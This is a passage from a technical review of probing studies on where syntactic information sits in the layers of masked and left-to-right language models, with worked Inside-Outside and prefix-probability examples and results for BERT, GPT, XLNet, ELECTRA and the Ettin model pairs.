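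Removing the attention mask alone gives each layer inputs unlike those in its training, and for most of the models the probing scores fell sharply. The researchers therefore trained each model briefly on what they call masked next token prediction. They replaced some words with underscores and had the model predict a hidden word from the vector at the previous position. Given "Anna _ the letters", the model has to predict "reads" from the vector of "Anna". Each vector is still used to predict the next word, as in the original training, but it can now include information from the words after the gap.

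The training took 1,000 steps, or about 100 minutes on one processor for the larger models. It changed only a small set of added weights and used Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen before. BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that the training therefore taught the models little beyond how to use later words.

They then trained linear probes on the frozen vectors to divide sentences into simple phrases such as "the letters". For the three models with detailed results, scores rose by 4% to 5% over the original left-to-right versions. Part-of-speech scores rose too. The network and the position of the predicted word stay the same, so the improvement probably comes from the newly visible words. It is smaller than the gain in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, as expected, because a simple phrase depends less on distant later words than a supertag does. But the short training could also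 be the cause, which a control given the same training with the old attention mask could rule out.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also compared each layer's vectors before and after removing the causal mask, without further training. The vectors changed greatly at almost every layer in two Llama models but hardly changed in Mistral-7B, which worked well with two-sided attention from the start. The researchers suspect that Mistral-7B was originally trained partly with two-sided attention. If so, it does not belong in the same cell of the table as GPT, and a study that treated it as a pure left-to-right model would mix the two factors.

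A simpler remedy is to give the model the sentence twice, without changing its weights, so that the second copy can draw on the first. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this method, called Echo, on 56 datasets for tasks such as search and sentence similarity. Using the second copy raised all four models' average scores, including from 42.5 to 50.3 for Mistral-7B and from 44.0 to 45.3 for Llama 3. Left-to-right models can therefore use later words when the input supplies them in time, as Zhao and Penn's supertagging results also suggested.

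Probing each layer on the second copy of a repeated sentence would keep the network and its training fixed. But repetition also changes the prediction task, because the model can copy the next word from the first copy. At "reads", for example, the upper layers might make the right part of the supertag readable only because they are predicting "the" as the next word. A profile from repeated sentences would therefore need to be compared with profiles from converted models, which cannot copy a hidden word.

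Tests of converted models have also tended to cover only one layer. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word meaning in models with two-sided attention, uses the last layer because it should in theory contain the richest information about context. The probing results for BERT contradict that assumption for syntax. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models of both kinds for 58 properties of word meaning that psychologists measure, and found that the last layer was rarely the best. If conversion moves information to a different depth, probing only the last layer could make the move look like a gain or a loss.

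### Models trained in matched pairs

Even similar published models tend to differ in more than the two factors in the table. According to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 have the same number of layers, hidden size and position encoding method. But BERT applies layer normalization after each sublayer, while GPT-2 applies it before, and they were trained on different text.

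*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ettin, a set of paired masked and left-to-right models with 17 million to 1 billion weights and 7 to 28 layers. Both models in a pair have the same size and design and were trained on the same two trillion tokens with the same settings. They differ only in their objective and attention mask. Comparing them rules out training data and size as explanations for any difference, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of missing right context, because the two models differ in both.

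Weller and colleagues' set of models is useful here because they trained each finished model on the other objective for another 50 billion tokens. For the left-to-right models, they used the method of BehnamGhader and colleagues, in which the model predicts a hidden word from the position before it. Each size therefore comes in four versions.

| Version | Words it sees | Where it predicts a word |
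|---|---|---|
| Masked | Both sides | At the word's own position |
| Left-to-right | Earlier words only | One position before |
| Left-to-right, then converted | Both sides | One position before |
| Masked, then converted | Earlier words only | One position before |

Comparing the supertag profiles of these versions would largely separate the two factors. The left-to-right model and its converted version predict from the same position, so a difference between their profiles would mostly reflect which words are visible to each. The converted version and the original masked model both have access to the whole sentence, so a difference between them would mostly reflect which word each vector must predict. As a check, the last version can be compared with the original left-to-right model. Both do the same task, so a difference between their profiles would mean that the earlier training was still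 shaping the layers.

That check matters because the extra training is only 2.5% of the original training. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, converted left-to-right models scored about the same as before, well below the masked models. They improved on a search task, but the converted model with 400 million weights still scored 41.4, against 42.2 for the original masked model. Conversion evidently does not produce the same model as two-sided training from the start. A low supertag score for a converted model could therefore mean that it had not fully learned to use the later words.

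Researchers seem not to have published a layer-by-layer study of syntax in the Ettin models, but they have tested the models' behaviour. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models, including Ettin, on rare constructions such as "let alone". Even very small models did well on grammatical form. Performance on meaning depended on the number of weights. The objective had no significant effect on it, although the two kinds of model required different scoring methods. So a difference between the layer profiles of an Ettin pair would not necessarily mean that one model had learned more grammar than the other.

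Another matched set of models gives some evidence on labels for single words, but not on layers. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) trained masked and left-to-right models of up to a billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them all with two-sided attention. The left-to-right models matched the masked ones at finding names of people, places and organisations, and did clearly better at 610 million weights. Next-word training therefore did not hurt performance on this kind of label once fine-tuning let the models use later words. The masked models still did better at sentence classification and question answering.

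This supports the view that missing context lowers GPT's scores for individual words more than the objective does. But labelling names is not a syntactic task, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that it may need little context.

The two matched sets of models gave conflicting results on conversion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that masked training works better when it starts from a left-to-right model than when it continues from a masked one. Weller and colleagues found that masked training from the start works better, and they attribute the conflict to the amount of text. A left-to-right model learns from predicting every token, but a masked model learns only from predicting the hidden ones. With 40% of tokens hidden, 100 billion tokens of text give a masked model about 40 billion predictions to learn from. The left-to-right model therefore has an early advantage that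 may disappear with longer training.

Two models trained on the same amount of text therefore may not have made the same number of predictions, and a difference between their layer profiles might only show that one was further along in training. Weller and colleagues saved 236 intermediate versions of each model, about one for every 8.5 billion tokens. Researchers could use these to compare profiles after equal numbers of predictions as well as after equal amounts of text.

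## What each objective requires a model to compute about sentence structure

Neither training objective uses grammatical labels, so it is not obvious why predicting words should produce syntactic information. The reason is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody knows the true probabilities of its words. Researchers have therefore trained models on artificial text generated from grammars whose probabilities they set. They can then calculate the best possible prediction of any word, identify which facts about sentence structure it depends on, and check whether a model's token vectors contain those facts.

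### A grammar with probabilities

A probabilistic context-free grammar starts with the symbol S and keeps replacing symbols until only words are left. Each rule replaces a symbol with two other symbols or with a word, and the probabilities of a symbol's rules sum to one. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol, not on its surroundings. This toy grammar can produce "Anna reads the letters":

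| Symbol | Possible replacements, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| S (sentence) | NP VP: 1 |
| NP (noun phrase) | Det N: 0.8; "Anna": 0.2 |
| VP (verb phrase) | V NP: 0.5; "sleeps": 0.4; "reads": 0.1 |
| V (verb with an object) | "reads": 0.6; "writes": 0.4 |
| Det (article) | "the": 1 |
| N (noun) | "letters": 0.5; "books": 0.5 |

The word "reads" can be a V, which needs an object, or a complete VP, which has none. The V is like a word with the CCG supertag `(S\NP)/NP`, and the VP is like a word with the supertag `S\NP`. The probability of "Anna reads the letters" is the product of the probabilities of the rules used. Omitting rules with probability 1, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.024.

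### Predicting a masked word

If the trainers hide "reads" in "Anna reads the letters", the best prediction gives every candidate word its exact probability given the rest of the sentence. With a larger grammar, the number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length, so listing them all is soon impractical. The Inside-Outside algorithm (Baker, 1979) avoids listing them by computing two probabilities for each symbol and each span of words.

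The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the words from i to j. For a single word, it is the probability of the rule that turns A into that word. For a longer span, it is

α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of symbols B and C that can replace A, and over every word k at which B could end. The algorithm therefore starts with single words and works up to longer spans.

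The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of producing all the other words in the sentence, with an A in place of words i to j. It is 1 for S over the whole sentence and 0 for any other symbol there. The algorithm works down from the whole sentence to single words:

β(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → C A) · α(C, k, i−1) · β(B, k, j) + Σ P(B → A C) · α(C, j+1, k) · β(B, i, k)

The first sum covers the cases in which A is the right-hand part of a larger phrase B, and the second covers those in which it is the left-hand part. The probability of word w in a gap at position i is then proportional to

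Σ β(A, i, i) · P(A → w)

summed over all symbols A. For the gap in the example, the calculation goes as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inside: NP over "Anna" | rule for "Anna" | 0.2 |
| Inside: NP over "the letters" | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Outside: VP over the gap and "the letters" | 1 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Outside: V over the gap | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Outside: VP over the gap alone | "the letters" would have no place in the sentence | 0 |

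The score is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 for "reads", 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 for "writes", and zero for "sleeps". The best prediction therefore gives "reads" a probability of 60% and "writes" 40%. If the sentence had ended at the gap, the best prediction would have given "sleeps" 80% and "reads" 20%.

The outside probabilities at a position indicate which grammatical roles fit there, much like a supertag. A masked language model needs this information to predict masked words well.

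In the toy grammar, however, a masked model can predict a missing verb just as well without the algorithm, by checking only the token after the gap. If "the" or "Anna" follows, the verb takes an object, and if the sentence ends there, it does not. How much structure masked training requires a model to compute depends on how often such local cues are enough.

### A transformer that runs the Inside-Outside algorithm

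*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) proves that a transformer can carry out the inside-outside algorithm exactly on sentences up to a chosen length L. In the construction, each token's vector stores the probabilities of all spans that start or end at that token. The first layer computes inside probabilities for two-word spans, the next for three-word spans, and so on. The upper half of the network then computes outside probabilities from the longest spans to the shortest. In each layer, one attention head per grammar symbol combines the information from the two ends of a span.

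For a grammar with N symbols and sentences of up to L words, the smaller version needs 2L − 1 layers, N heads per layer and vectors of 2NL + 1 numbers. With six symbols and sentences of up to four words, that would be seven layers with six heads each. An English grammar learned from the Penn Treebank has 1,600 symbols, so for sentences of average length, 25 words, the network would need about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per vector. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per vector.

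Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads to 15 by keeping only the most common symbols and compressing their probabilities. For 25-word sentences, the vectors shrink to 1,275 numbers. The approximate algorithm had an F1 score of 71.3% on recovering the phrases of newspaper sentences, compared with 78.8% for the exact one. F1 combines the share of true phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are correct. They could not bring the number of layers close to BERT's.

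The proof needs the limit on sentence length. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that standard transformers cannot recognise all context-free languages if widely held conjectures about computational complexity are true. But the number of layers need not grow as fast as in Zhao and colleagues' construction. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* describes a transformer parser whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sentence length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of layers.

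Zhao and colleagues also proved that the Inside-Outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Any other method that gives the same probabilities achieves the same loss, so the proof doesn't show that a trained model uses the algorithm. To see what training produces, they trained masked models of RoBERTa's design on ten million sentences generated from the English grammar. Words in these sentences depend on each other only through the grammar, so a probe cannot use meaning as a substitute for syntax.

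A linear probe on the best layer of the twelve-layer model recovered phrases with an F1 of 71.3%, compared with 81.6% for the exact algorithm with full knowledge of the grammar. On layer 0, the probe scored below 41%. Other probes used the last layer to predict the probability that a given span forms a phrase, which the algorithm obtains by multiplying inside and outside probabilities. On newspaper sentences, the predictions of a probe with a small hidden layer correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans.

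The evidence for long spans is weaker than these correlations suggest. In a control task with random labels, the hidden-layer probe still reached 0.68 for ten-word spans. A linear probe did worse on the real values (0.51) than on the random ones (0.58).

The trained models also don't seem to follow the construction layer by layer. Their parsing scores levelled off at layer 3 or 4, where the construction would have covered spans of only four or five words. A model with three layers predicted masked words as well as the twelve-layer one and scored only 1.4 points lower on phrases. Much of the phrase structure can also be predicted from neighbouring words. The small hidden-layer probe reached 62.7% when the researchers gave it the layer 0 vectors of three neighbouring words, which the network's layers had not yet processed. The researchers acknowledge that the models may use a mechanism quite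 unlike Inside-Outside that happens to make the same probabilities readable.

### Predicting the next word

Zhao and colleagues left left-to-right models to future work. The best prediction for these models rests on a different quantity, the prefix probability. This is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far:

π(x₁ … xᵢ) = Σ P(x₁ … xᵢ y)

where y runs over every possible continuation, including none. The probability of the next word w is π(x₁ … xᵢ w) / π(x₁ … xᵢ).

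After "Anna reads" in the toy grammar, the sentence may end or an object may follow. With an object still to come, the words so far have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. With "reads" as a complete verb phrase, they have a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The prefix probability is the sum, 0.08.

| What comes next | Prefix probability | Best next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 60% |
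| End of sentence | 0.02 | 25% |
| "Anna" | 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 | 15% |

At this point, "reads" has a 75% probability of taking an object. The left part of its supertag, the subject, is already determined, but even the best model can only assign probabilities to the right part. The next token, "the", resolves the uncertainty, but the attention mask keeps that information out of the vector for "reads".

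Next-word prediction also requires the vector of a noun to reflect whether its phrase is a subject or an object. When a sentence starts with "the letters", a verb still has to come, whereas after "Anna reads the letters" the sentence can end.

For larger grammars, the computation still uses inside probabilities, but only for phrases that are already complete. If π(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces a string beginning with words i to j, then for spans of more than one word

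π(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · [ π(B, i, j) + Σ α(B, i, k) · π(C, k+1, j) ]

Either all the words so far belong to B, or B ended at some word k and C has begun. The formula becomes circular when a phrase can begin with a phrase of the same kind, as in "Anna's brother's letters". According to *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars*, Jelinek and Lafferty solved this problem in 1991, and in the simplest case the solution takes a single matrix inversion.

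### Which kind of model learns deeper structure

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) compares the two kinds of model on artificial grammars that are much harder than the toy one. The grammars have seven levels, from the root symbol down to the tokens. The five grammars that the researchers mainly study typically produce sentences of 200 to 350 tokens but use only three different tokens, so short stretches of text are highly ambiguous. The researchers trained models of GPT-2's design to predict the next token, and DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, to restore masked tokens. All the models had 12 layers.

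They then trained linear probes on the last layer to identify the phrase containing each token at every level of the tree. These probes could combine vectors from all positions in the sentence, which removes most of the disadvantage that a left-to-right model has when a probe uses only one word's vector. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the hardest grammar. The second GPT column is for a version that encodes relative positions as DeBERTa does, which makes it the fairer comparison.

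| Levels above the tokens | GPT-2 design | GPT-2 design, relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The masked model scores higher than the left-to-right model on smaller phrases but much lower on the largest, where it is only nine points above an untrained network. It also scores lower near the root on the second-hardest grammar. On the other five grammars, it reaches at least 99% at every level.

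The models also differ in where they store the structure. In the left-to-right models, the vector of a phrase's last token, sometimes together with those of the adjacent tokens, is enough to identify the phrase. The last token is the first position whose vector can depend on the whole phrase. DeBERTa's vectors at these positions do not contain the same information about large phrases.

The attention patterns of the left-to-right models fit this arrangement. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance between tokens and found that tokens at the ends of phrases attended most to the nearest earlier phrase ends. To join a finished phrase B with a phrase C that has just ended, a model has to fetch the result for B from B's last token. Working out which symbols can come next requires similar steps. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the models do something like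 the classical parsing algorithms, though they say that identifying the exact procedure is nearly impossible.

They attribute the masked model's weakness to its objective. To restore a missing token, a model may need only the 20 or so tokens around it, and it can match patterns in them without working out the whole tree. The toy grammar allowed the same shortcut, since the token after the gap was enough. A left-to-right model regularly reaches points where several phrases end at once, and what comes next then depends on the largest phrase still open.

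The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The comparison with DeBERTa uses only the last layer, and the layer-by-layer results cover only the left-to-right models. In BERT, supertags and labels for larger phrases are easiest to decode around layer 8, so DeBERTa's middle layers might also contain more about large phrases than its last. DeBERTa also learned from predicting only 15% of the tokens, while a left-to-right model predicts nearly all of them, and the researchers trained each model only once. Probing all of DeBERTa's layers would address the first problem. Hiding long stretches of text, so that the model can't rely on nearby tokens to predict the missing ones, would test the explanation.

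English is probably easier for a model than these grammars, because its sentences are far shorter and a word such as "letters" limits what can appear around it much more than one of three recurring tokens does. The masked model did well on the five easier grammars, so its failure on the hardest two is no reason to expect BERT to miss the upper structure of English sentences. In Liu and colleagues' probes, BERT-base still outperformed GPT on the largest phrases they tested, though by much less than on supertags.

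### Tree shapes and the order of layers

The Inside-Outside algorithm suggests that a model computes phrases in the lower half of its layers and each word's role in the upper half. Zhao and colleagues' construction computes the outside probabilities of single words last, so a supertag probe should be most accurate at the top. BERT's supertag accuracy instead peaks two thirds of the way up and then declines, which is further evidence that real masked models do not carry out the algorithm in this form.

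A masked model can also compute its predictions without separate upward and downward passes. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, trained four-layer masked models on 16-token sentences whose trees all had the same four-level shape. The models' predictions came close to the exact probabilities, although Zhao and colleagues' construction would take about 32 layers for sentences of this length. Using probes, Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that each layer added roughly one level of the tree. They also showed theoretically that four layers can be enough if the vectors have room to store the intermediate results of both passes at once.

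Their grammar is easier to parse than English because the tree always has the same shape and each pair of symbols has only one possible parent. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) tested how much the fixed shape matters by training left-to-right models to predict the last token of sentences from a three-level grammar in which a symbol can split into two or three parts. When every training sentence had the same shape, a three-layer model again added one level per layer. After each layer, a linear probe could make the best prediction possible with one more level of rules than after the previous layer.

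When the tree shapes varied, three layers were not enough, even with much longer training. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol for the largest phrase became readable by the middle of the network, and the second half gradually improved the prediction of the last token. The objective and the grammar's rules were the same whether or not the shapes varied, so the variety of shapes alone changed which layers held the structure. The result for varied shapes is more relevant to English, because English sentences also vary in shape.

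Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that phrases nearer the root became readable only in later layers of their left-to-right models, whose training sentences also varied in shape. None of these studies compares masked and left-to-right models layer by layer on the same grammar. With fixed trees, both kinds of model added about one level of the tree per layer, so there is no sign so far that the objective determines the order in which phrases of different sizes appear. Training a masked model on Parley's sentences of varying shape would show whether its phrase structure is also complete by the middle layer.

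## XLNet, ELECTRA and the spread of syntax over individual neurons

XLNet and ELECTRA are about the same size as BERT-base but have different training objectives. As in BERT, each token vector that a probe reads can contain information from the whole sentence, so missing right context cannot explain differences between the three models' layer profiles. Comparing the models is therefore a further test of whether the training objective affects which layers encode syntax.

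### Predicting words in a shuffled order

Yang and colleagues introduced XLNet in 2019. It predicts words one after another, as GPT does, but in a random order. For "Anna reads the letters", the order might be "letters", "Anna", "reads", "the". The model then predicts "Anna" from "letters", "reads" from "letters" and "Anna", and "the" from the other three words. The words keep their real positions in the sentence, and the attention mask hides those that come later in the random order. Because the order changes each time, the model learns to use context on both sides of a word.

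The procedure also lets XLNet use one missing word to predict another. If BERT's trainers hide both "reads" and "letters", BERT has to predict each without knowing the other.

XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order, so the next word could be anywhere in the sentence. The model therefore needs the position of that word as input, but not the word itself. To allow this, XLNet computes two vectors per token at each layer. The content vector includes the token's own word and supplies information to other tokens. The query vector includes the token's position and the words already revealed, but not the token's own word, which the model predicts from the query vector at the top layer. After training, users normally discard the query vectors and remove the attention mask, so probes use the content vectors.

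XLNet predicts one word at a time, so researchers often call it autoregressive, but its vectors can contain information from later words, unlike those of a left-to-right language model.

### Detecting replaced words

ELECTRA, which Kevin Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020, is trained as two networks. The generator is a masked language model that fills in hidden words. If "reads" is masked in "Anna reads the letters", the generator might produce "writes". The discriminator then receives "Anna writes the letters" and classifies each token as original or replaced. If the generator produces "reads", the correct label for that token is "original". After training, users keep only the discriminator, which is the network researchers probe.

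The top-layer vectors of ELECTRA's discriminator only have to support a yes-or-no decision about each token, rather than pick one word from a vocabulary of thousands. But a replacement such as "writes" fits the grammar of the sentence, so the discriminator often has to notice that a word is slightly less likely than it should be. Unlike BERT, it also learns from every token.

### Dependency labels in the three models

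Fayyaz and colleagues probed the twelve-layer versions of the three models on five tasks: dependency labels, named entities, semantic roles (such as who did something and why), coreference and relations between nouns. They measured MDL compression, which is higher when a probe learns the labels accurately from few examples. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words in a pair. The table gives compression for these labels at selected layers and the centre of gravity calculated from all thirteen layers.

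| Layer | XLNet | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.01 | 5.99 | 6.35 |
| 1 | 9.39 | 8.39 | 9.33 |
| 3 | 13.18 | 10.75 | 10.97 |
| 6 | 14.13 | 14.45 | 14.42 |
| 8 | 13.30 | 15.25 | 16.15 |
| 10 | 11.63 | 13.17 | 15.76 |
| 11 | 10.42 | 12.08 | 15.44 |
| 12 | 7.26 | 11.06 | 13.62 |
| Centre of gravity | 6.11 | 6.52 | 6.70 |

XLNet peaks at layer 6, while BERT and ELECTRA peak at layer 8. XLNet also improves much faster, making 90% of its total gain over layer 0 by layer 3, compared with 51% for BERT and 47% for ELECTRA. All three decline towards the top layers, XLNet by 49% from its peak, BERT by 27% and ELECTRA by 16%.

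Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge sits in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. The XLNet result holds on all five tasks, but the evidence for ELECTRA is weaker. ELECTRA's dependency curve is nearly the same as BERT's at layers 5 and 6, and its centre is higher mainly because the curve falls less after those layers. On coreference, ELECTRA's centre is clearly higher than BERT's (6.8 against 6.5), but on semantic roles and relations the centres differ by only about 0.03 layers. On named entities, ELECTRA's centre is lower (6.4 against 6.5).

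The layer-by-layer supertag probes of Dalvi and colleagues confirm that syntactic information appears early in XLNet. XLNet reaches 88.7% at layer 1, compared with 78.9% for BERT, which does not match XLNet's layer 1 score until layer 4. XLNet peaks at 92.4% at layer 5, slightly above BERT's best of 91.9%, then falls to 86.0% at layer 12. So a model trained to predict one word after another can match BERT on supertags if its vectors can draw on the words to the right. This is further evidence that GPT's low scores come mainly from its attention mask.

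### Is restoring words the cause?

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the training objectives. BERT and XLNet must recover input words in their final layers, which Fayyaz and colleagues describe as a surface task. Like Voita and colleagues, they think this makes the upper layers' vectors less contextual, so some linguistic information may fade. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words, which depends more on context, so its objective is more likely to preserve such information up to the top layer.

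This fits the contrast between BERT and ELECTRA above layer 8. But BERT and XLNet both have to produce words, so it doesn't explain why XLNet peaks earlier. It also doesn't explain why XLNet rises so quickly in its first three layers.

It is also doubtful for XLNet's top layer, because probes read the content vectors there, while the model predicts words from the query vectors. In training, the content vectors of layer 11 supply information to layer 12, but nothing uses those of layer 12. The prediction task therefore does not train the model to keep syntax, or anything else, readable in them. This may be why dependency compression drops by 30% and supertag accuracy by more than four points in that single layer. Leaving out layer 12 does not change the order of the models, however, with centres of gravity for dependency labels of 5.8 for XLNet, 6.1 for BERT and 6.2 for ELECTRA.

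The published models differ in more than their objectives. XLNet uses a modified architecture, Transformer-XL, and took more compute to train than BERT. A better test would train two networks of the same design on the same sentences, with some words replaced by a generator. One would mark the replaced tokens, and the other would restore the original word at every position. Both would learn from every token, which removes another difference between BERT and ELECTRA. If restoring words causes the decline, only the second network should lose much dependency information in its upper layers.

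### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning gives a trained model a new objective, so it also shows how far an objective can shift a layer profile. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and repeated the probes. For dependency labels, the centre of gravity moved down by 0.11 layers in BERT, 0.15 in ELECTRA and 0.34 in XLNet. Most of the change came from losses near the top. At layer 12, compression fell from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT and from 13.62 to 11.98 in ELECTRA, but from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet. The researchers suspect that XLNet's upper layers change more because they already held less specific knowledge before fine-tuning.

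In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks and probed them for part of speech, simple phrases and word meaning. BERT generally kept this information up to layer 9. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose it at about layer 5, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 35% for RoBERTa and more than 70% for XLNet. The training objective is unlikely to fully explain this difference, because RoBERTa is a masked language model like BERT but lost information more like XLNet did.

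The upper layers also kept more linguistic information after fine-tuning on some tasks (STS, RTE and MRPC) than on others (SST, QNLI and MNLI). Durrani and colleagues infer that linguistic knowledge is more important for the first group. But the data sets in that group are also far smaller, with about 2,500 to 5,700 training examples against 67,000 to 393,000 in the other group, according to Dalvi and colleagues. The models may therefore have changed less because they had less training. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples would separate the two explanations.

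### Ranking individual neurons

A layer profile treats each token vector as a unit. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, instead studied the individual numbers in each vector, which they call neurons. Some neurons respond to recognisable categories, such as one in layer 1 of RoBERTa that takes high values for superlatives like "biggest" and "deadliest".

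The researchers joined the vectors of all layers, which gives 9,984 neurons per word in BERT and XLNet, and trained one linear probe on the whole. Its training minimises

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the probe's weights. The two added terms, together called the elastic net, penalise large weights in different ways. Suppose that two neurons carry identical information. Giving one of them a weight of 1, or each a weight of 0.5, costs the same under the first penalty. Under the second, the single weight costs 1 and the shared weights only 0.5. The first penalty favours using few neurons, and the second favours spreading the weight over neurons that carry the same information.

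To rank neurons, the method sorts them by the size of their weights for each label. It takes the top neurons that together make up a small share of the label's total weight, pools these sets across all labels, and repeats this with a larger share. Neurons that enter the pool early rank highest. The researchers then retrained the probe on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy was within half a point of the probe trained on all neurons.

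| | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | Original ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Supertag accuracy with all (%) | 92.16 | 92.55 | 91.70 | 91.19 |
| Neurons kept for supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |
| Supertag accuracy with these (%) | 92.36 | 92.39 | 91.39 | 90.95 |
| Neurons kept for part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |

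Predicting supertags takes several times as many neurons as predicting part of speech in every model except the original ELMo, where the ratio is just under three. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of syntax, but part of the reason may be that the probe has to distinguish 1,272 supertags and only 44 parts of speech. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing sentences into simple phrases took about 1,000 neurons in BERT and XLNet even though that task has only 22 labels.

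The percentages also depend on the size of the model. Both versions of ELMo keep a third of their neurons, but in the original ELMo that is fewer neurons than BERT needs. The percentages depend even more on how much loss of accuracy is allowed. When the limit was two points instead of half a point, 698 neurons in BERT were enough to predict supertags with 91.73% accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues, who used less training text and accepted a larger loss, needed only 330.

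Probes can also perform well on other sets of neurons. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, retrained probes on the same number of neurons chosen at random. For simple phrases in BERT, probes scored 92.6% on the random set, 95.0% on the top set and 91.6% on the lowest-ranked neurons. The size of the smallest set that keeps a probe's accuracy therefore estimates how compactly the information can be read, but does not show that the other 85% of neurons lack it.

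### Top neurons in the highest layers, best layers in the middle

The 2020 study reports that the top supertag neurons come mainly from the final layer in XLNet and both versions of ELMo. In BERT they are spread over all layers, though the final layers still contribute most. The 2023 study finds the same for BERT and XLNet, and finds that RoBERTa resembles XLNet. Both studies place supertagging in the highest layers and describe this as consistent with earlier layer-by-layer work.

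Separate probes for supertags score highest in the middle layers of both BERT and XLNet, which does not match where the top neurons are. XLNet's final layer supplies the most top neurons but scores lower than every other layer except layer 0.

The charts in the 2023 study by Durrani and colleagues show how unevenly syntactic neurons are spread across layers. For supertags, the vertical scale runs to about 175 neurons per layer for BERT, 200 for RoBERTa and 500 for XLNet. If the charts count sets of about 1,500 neurons, an even spread would put 115 in each layer. BERT's fullest layer is then only moderately above average, while XLNet's holds about a third of the set. The study's text places the majority of RoBERTa's neurons in the final layer, but that layer holds only around 200, which may be more than any other layer but cannot be a majority.

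The results probably conflict because the two methods measure different things. A separate probe measures how well supertags can be read from one layer alone. The ranking shows which neurons receive large weights when all layers are available, so neurons with many near-copies tend to rank lower. Suppose five middle layers each contain a copy of a very useful neuron, and the probe divides a total weight of 1 equally among them. Each copy gets 0.2. A less useful neuron that exists only in layer 12 might get 0.4 and would rank above all five.

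The middle layers contain many neurons that nearly duplicate others. When Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons with strongly correlated values, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two neighbouring ones, and the final layer resembled its neighbour least. They also found that a probe on layers 0 to 2 of XLNet reached 90.3% on supertags, against 90.8% with all thirteen layers, so a probe can do almost as well without the final layer's neurons, even though they may rank high.

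The ranking is also less reliable for supertags than for other labels. Durrani and colleagues tested it by setting 80% of the neurons to zero without retraining the probe. For part of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.2% when they kept the top-ranked fifth of neurons and 28.5% when they kept a random fifth. For supertags, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%. Another weakness is that the ranking gives every supertag equal weight, however rare, whereas a layer's accuracy depends almost entirely on the common ones.

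Near-copies cannot explain everything. With the same method, the 2023 study found the top neurons for dependency labels mainly at layers 4 and 5, in English, German and French. The final layer is just as distinctive when the labels are dependency relations, so something about the supertags or the probe's settings must also matter. An easy check would be to add an exact copy of XLNet's final layer to the probe's input. If many of that layer's neurons then dropped in the ranking, that would show that the ranking partly reflects how rare a neuron's information is. Until this is settled, separate probes are the better guide to where supertags are easiest to read.

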